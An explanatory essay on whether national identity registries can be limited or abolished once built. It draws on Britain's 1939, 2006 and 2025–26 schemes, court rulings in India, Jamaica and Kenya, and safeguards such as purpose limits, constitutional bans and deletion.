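A government that acts early can destroy its own records much more easily than the Dutch resistance could. In February 2011 the British Home Office shredded about 500 hard disks and 100 tapes that held the register for a national identity card. Only about 15,000 people had bought the card, and no important service depended on it. Defenders of registries can cite this as evidence that a democracy can abolish a registry it has built, though critics can reply that Britain acted just before it would have been too late.

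### How a registry becomes hard to leave

When a registry is used for purposes beyond its original ones, critics call it function creep. The American Social Security number is a classic case. The government introduced it in 1936 to record workers' earnings for their pensions, and for decades the cards carried a warning that they were not for identification. But nearly every worker already had a number, and using it was cheaper than creating a new one. In 1943 the president told federal agencies to use it when they created new systems of personal records, and the tax agency adopted it in the 1960s. In 1974 Congress barred public bodies from denying people their rights for refusing to give the number, but it exempted systems that already required it.

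A voluntary credential can become compulsory in practice without any change in the law. Suppose an office serves 10,000 people a year and spends £100,000 on a counter for people without the credential. If half of the 10,000 use the counter, it costs £20 per person. If 98% have the credential, only 200 people use the counter, at £500 each, and a manager under pressure to save money will want to close it. Many of those still using it probably cannot get the credential at all. European law makes the EU's wallet optional, but offices that accept it will still face this pressure.

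Abolition similarly gets more expensive as more services rely on a registry. If a registry costs £200 million a year to run and each service that relies on it would need £20 million to switch to something else, a government that abolished it when three services used it would recover the cost in under four months. With 39 services, that would take almost four years, and the ministers who paid for the change might be out of office before it saved any money.

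Using a registry to vouch for recordings would create another obstacle to abolishing it. Courts and archives would hold signed videos whose value depended on being able to check the signatures years later. A government that closed the registry could delete people's personal details but would have to preserve the public keys and the evidence of when each was valid.

### The wartime register

Parliament passed the National Registration Act on 5 September 1939, two days after Britain declared war on Germany. Householders filled in forms on 29 September, and 65,000 enumerators then checked them and handed out about 45 million identity cards. The government wanted to manage the workforce, prepare for rationing and replace population figures from the 1931 census. By 1950, 39 government agencies were using the records.

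The Act was supposed to last only as long as the emergency, but it left the government to declare when the emergency had ended. In December 1950 a policeman stopped Harry Willcock, a dry-cleaning manager, in his car in north London and demanded his identity card. Willcock refused to produce it. Magistrates convicted him but did not punish him, and he appealed, arguing that the emergency was over.

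The High Court rejected that argument in 1951 because the government had ended other wartime laws but not this one. Lord Goddard, the Lord Chief Justice, nevertheless criticised the police for demanding cards from every motorist they stopped. He said Parliament had passed the Act for security, and that using it this way turned law-abiding people into lawbreakers. The judgment left the law unchanged but embarrassed the government and encouraged the campaign against the cards.

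A new Conservative government ended the duty to carry an identity card in February 1952, and the Act expired that May. Food rationing, one of the cards' original purposes, continued until 1954, so officials could evidently manage it without them. But the National Health Service had built its own central register on the wartime register and went on updating the original books until 1991. The registration numbers also survived in National Insurance. Abolition therefore made much more difference to motorists stopped by the police than to people worried about the government holding a list of the whole population.

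### The card of 2006

The Identity Cards Act 2006 created a National Identity Register, meant to hold each person's name, fingerprints and address history, along with a record of checks made against their entry. The government intended to register people when they applied for a passport, so refusing to register would eventually have meant giving up foreign travel. The Act stated the register's purposes, but they covered most government activities, including national security, immigration control, the prevention of crime and "the efficient and effective provision of public services".

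The Conservatives and Liberal Democrats, who had both opposed the scheme, formed a coalition in May 2010. Parliament repealed the Act that December, the cards stopped being valid in January 2011, and the Home Office destroyed the register the next month. Accounts therefore date the end of the scheme to 2010 or 2011. Cardholders who had paid £30 got no refund.

The coalition kept the biometric cards that the Home Office had been issuing to foreign nationals since 2008 under a separate law. Most cardholders could not vote in a general election. The later requirement that landlords and employers check immigration status, which badly harmed the Windrush generation, also relied on the idea that people should prove their status to strangers.

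### The digital ID of 2025

In September 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced a phone-based digital ID that people would need by 2029 to prove their right to work. According to Linkomies in *E-petition gathers 2.9 million signatures against digital ID cards*, it would contain a person's name, date of birth, photograph and nationality or residence status, and possibly their address. The government did not estimate savings large enough to quiet the opposition, and forecasters put the cost at £1.8 billion over three years.

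Opponents focused on what the ID might become. A group of MPs proposed a motion that recalled the abolition of 1952 and warned of a "checkpoint society" (TheyWorkForYou, *Digital ID*, 2025). Thirteen campaign groups listed "mission creep" among their objections in a joint briefing (Open Rights Group, 2025; Statewatch, *Joint briefing on the “do not introduce digital ID cards” parliamentary petition*). In the debate on 8 December, one speaker complained that the prime minister was already suggesting uses in childcare and welfare, although the ID was supposed to be compulsory only for workers (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The petition that prompted the debate, *Do not introduce Digital ID cards*, closed with 2,984,193 signatures (UK Parliament).

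In January 2026 the government dropped the compulsory ID but kept its plan for compulsory digital checks on the right to work. Beyond the Vote's *Mandatory to manageable* (2026), a summary of a report by the Commons Home Affairs Committee, attributes the change to the public reaction and to concerns inside government. The main justification for the ID also shifted from illegal working to public services in about six months, before anybody held one. Westminster Brief's *Digital ID* (2026) reports that Josh Simons, the minister responsible, told the Commons on 15 January that the programme's first objective was to make the state work better. It also reports that in March another minister opened a consultation on the ID as the way to reach public services by phone or computer.

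Making the scheme voluntary won over some sceptics. In *Rewiring the state* (2026), the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee supported the decision not to make the ID compulsory but found the scheme's design, cost and scope uncertain. It also doubted that the government's existing systems could keep people's data secure.

On 18 July 2026 a spokesperson for Andy Burnham, who was about to replace Starmer, said the new government would drop the digital ID scheme. They said the money and time would go to needs such as the cost of living, according to New Vision's *UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme* (2026). SC Media's *UK government scraps controversial digital ID card scheme* (2026) adds that the savings would help pay for a tax cut on electricity bills, although it was unclear whether the government had ever set aside the full sum. Burnham could therefore cancel the scheme because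 of its cost without accepting the critics' argument about liberty.

Britain still has digital identity checks after cancelling its national ID. Employers must still check the right to work, and can already do so digitally. In September, Burt's *UK lawmakers grapple with divide between working digital ID sector, future plans* (2026) described certified private verification as close to becoming mandatory. Five days earlier, Burt's *UK guidance indicates only gov’t digital ID wallet will get primary credentials* (2026) reported that official guidance still referred to a government wallet. Certified private companies would apparently get only derived credentials, which are based on the originals in that wallet. If so, these companies would depend on the government's app even though the national ID was cancelled. More than 1.5 million people in Britain do not own a smartphone, according to Bangor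 University (2026), so they would need another way to prove who they are.

The government has also begun to discuss digital identity with the EU. At their summit on 20 November 2026 the two sides concluded agreements on food standards, emissions trading and a youth scheme, according to the House of Commons Library's *UK–EU summit agreements 2026* (2026), but none on digital identity. They also plan a "digital partnership" for 2027. Its details are not settled, but it could cover digital wallets and trust services, the businesses that issue signatures and certificates, Shepherd reports in *UK-EU 'digital partnership' proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders* (2026). The two sides could agree to recognise each other's signatures, which would not require a British national ID. They could also agree that British wallets should meet European rules, which would give ministers a new reason to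 expand the government's wallet.

### What courts ordered in India, Jamaica and Kenya

British opponents won through Parliament and elections. In the other three countries people went to court, and the registries were at very different stages when judges considered them.

From 2013, India's Supreme Court repeatedly said that nobody should lose services for lack of an Aadhaar number, but agencies kept asking for one. When the court gave its main ruling in September 2018, more than 1.2 billion people had numbers. Four of the five judges upheld the system for welfare payments and income tax. They stopped private companies from using the central database under the Aadhaar Act, ended compulsory linking to bank accounts and mobile phones, and cut the time the Aadhaar authority could keep records of identity checks from five years to six months. Justice Chandrachud dissented, finding the whole Act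 unconstitutional.

The limit on companies did not last long. In March 2019 the government issued an ordinance that let banks and phone companies use Aadhaar again if the customer agreed, and Parliament made the change permanent that July, ten months after the ruling. In January 2025 new rules let other private organisations apply to use Aadhaar for purposes including making life easier for residents. The ban on compulsory linking to bank accounts and phones had more effect, since the 2019 law gave customers the right to use other documents instead, though many may not know it.

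Jamaica's Supreme Court struck down the country's entire registry law in April 2019, before the scheme began. The 2017 law would have made everyone enrol with biometric data or risk a fine, and citizens would have needed a registry number to deal with public bodies. The three judges found that the government had not justified such an intrusion, and that the law treated citizens worse than foreigners, who could have used other documents. Chief Justice Sykes drew heavily on Chandrachud's dissent. The government then wrote a new law, passed in 2021, which made enrolment voluntary and created an inspectorate to supervise the system. Jamaica therefore still got a national registry, but anyone who wants to stay out of it is in a much better position than under the first law.

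Kenya's government collected data on nearly 38 million people in 2019 for a system known as Huduma Namba, or "service number". While a court challenge was pending, judges barred officials from making enrolment compulsory or refusing services to people who had not enrolled. In January 2020 the High Court ruled that the government could not record people's DNA or use satellites to record where their homes were. It let the rest continue only under a comprehensive legal framework, because Kenya had not put its new data protection law into effect.

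The government issued regulations that October and began distributing cards in November. In October 2021 another High Court judge found this illegal because officials had not first assessed the risks to people's data, as the data protection law required, and ordered them to do so. A new government abandoned Huduma Namba after the 2022 election, but introduced another lifelong number, Maisha Namba, in 2023. A court suspended that scheme in December 2023 and let it resume two months later. The rulings removed the most intrusive data and forced the government to follow its own law, but they did not stop Kenya from giving each person a single number.

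### Which safeguards held

A statutory purpose limit lasts only as long as a majority wants to keep it. Germany began giving residents a tax number in 2008, and the law restricted it almost entirely to tax. In 2021 Parliament chose the same number to connect about 50 official registers, because everybody already had it. India's limit lasted less than a year. The wording of a limit also matters, since the list of purposes in Britain's 2006 Act was so broad that it ruled out very little.

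Constitutional limits have a better record. Portugal's 1976 constitution forbids giving citizens a single national number, and the combined identity card introduced in 2007 listed separate civil, tax, health and social security numbers. In 1991 Hungary's Constitutional Court struck down a universal number for unrestricted use, and Hungarians still have separate tax and social security numbers. These rules make linking records harder, though AI can match records that share no number.

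Independent oversight worked best when it could stop a scheme before people depended on it. Kenya's first data protection commissioner took office only in November 2020, the month the cards came out, and it took a lawsuit to enforce the risk assessment. Overseers also need to see what officials have been told, which was at issue in Britain's 2026 argument over the unpublished minutes of the government's digital ID advisory group. Advisers may speak more frankly in private, but without the minutes Parliament cannot tell whether anyone warned ministers about later uses, or proposed them. Publishing the minutes after a short delay would protect some frankness and still let critics see them before the government signed large contracts.

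Deletion is the only safeguard that also protects people from a future government, but officials have mostly deleted registries that were small or no longer useful. Singapore, a partial exception, promised to use data from its Covid-19 app, TraceTogether, only for contact tracing. In January 2021, when nearly four in five residents had joined, a minister told Parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. Parliament then limited that use to serious crimes such as murder and terrorism. In 2023 the health ministry shut the system down and said it had deleted the data, except for some connected with a murder case. The end of the pandemic made this easier, since no service needed the data any more. Deletion can also hurt the people in the records, as when Britain's Home Office destroyed cards that could have helped Windrush migrants.

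A right to prove identity by another method protects individuals and obliges offices to keep the alternative running, so the government can still abandon the registry later. But the right is useful only if staff respect it. India's Aadhaar Act lets people without a number prove their identity in other ways, yet poor households in Jharkhand still lost their rations. The right would be much more effective if inspectors tested compliance and offices were penalized for refusing, so that hungry people did not have to enforce it against shopkeepers themselves.

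### What would settle the question

The table sets out how far each scheme had got when opponents succeeded, and what remained afterwards.

| Scheme | Reach at the time | Result | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1952 | Nearly everyone | Abolished the cards | Register and numbers, in other services |
| Britain, 2010–11 | About 15,000 cards | Abolished the cards and destroyed the register | Separate cards for foreign nationals |
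| Britain, 2026 | None issued | Cancelled | Digital work checks and plans for a government wallet |
| India, 2018 | More than 1.2 billion people | Limited by the court | The registry, with company use restored by consent |
| Jamaica, 2019 | Not yet started | Struck down | A voluntary scheme under a 2021 law |
| Kenya, 2020–21 | Nearly 38 million people | Limited, then halted | A new number from 2023 |

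None of these countries abolished a registry that covered most of its population without replacing it. The two clearest retreats, Britain's in 2011 and Jamaica's in 2019, came when few people or none had enrolled. This supports the critics on abolition, but the table has only six cases, all chosen because somebody fought the scheme and won at least something. Including countries where nobody could sue, or where a challenge failed, would make retreat look rarer. Soviet citizens, for instance, had no court in which to contest the internal passport.

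A fair test would cover every national registry set up since about 1900, including those in dictatorships. For each, researchers would record how many people and services relied on it, whether anyone tried to limit or abolish it, and whether the change was still in force 10 and 20 years later. They would also have to distinguish registries that people could not leave from those they did not want to leave. Sweden has given its residents a personal number since 1947, but the system's survival is weak evidence of lock-in if most Swedes are content with it. The useful cases are those in which a government or a majority tried to limit or abolish a registry.

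If the critics are right, it should become very rare for a registry to be limited or abolished once it covers most people, even in countries with independent courts. If the defenders are right, limits should often survive in such countries however large the registry is. Portugal and Hungary give the defenders some support, while India and Germany support the critics. The evidence so far suggests that a registry is unlikely to be abolished once built, so a country that is unsure should settle the registry's limits before enrolment begins.
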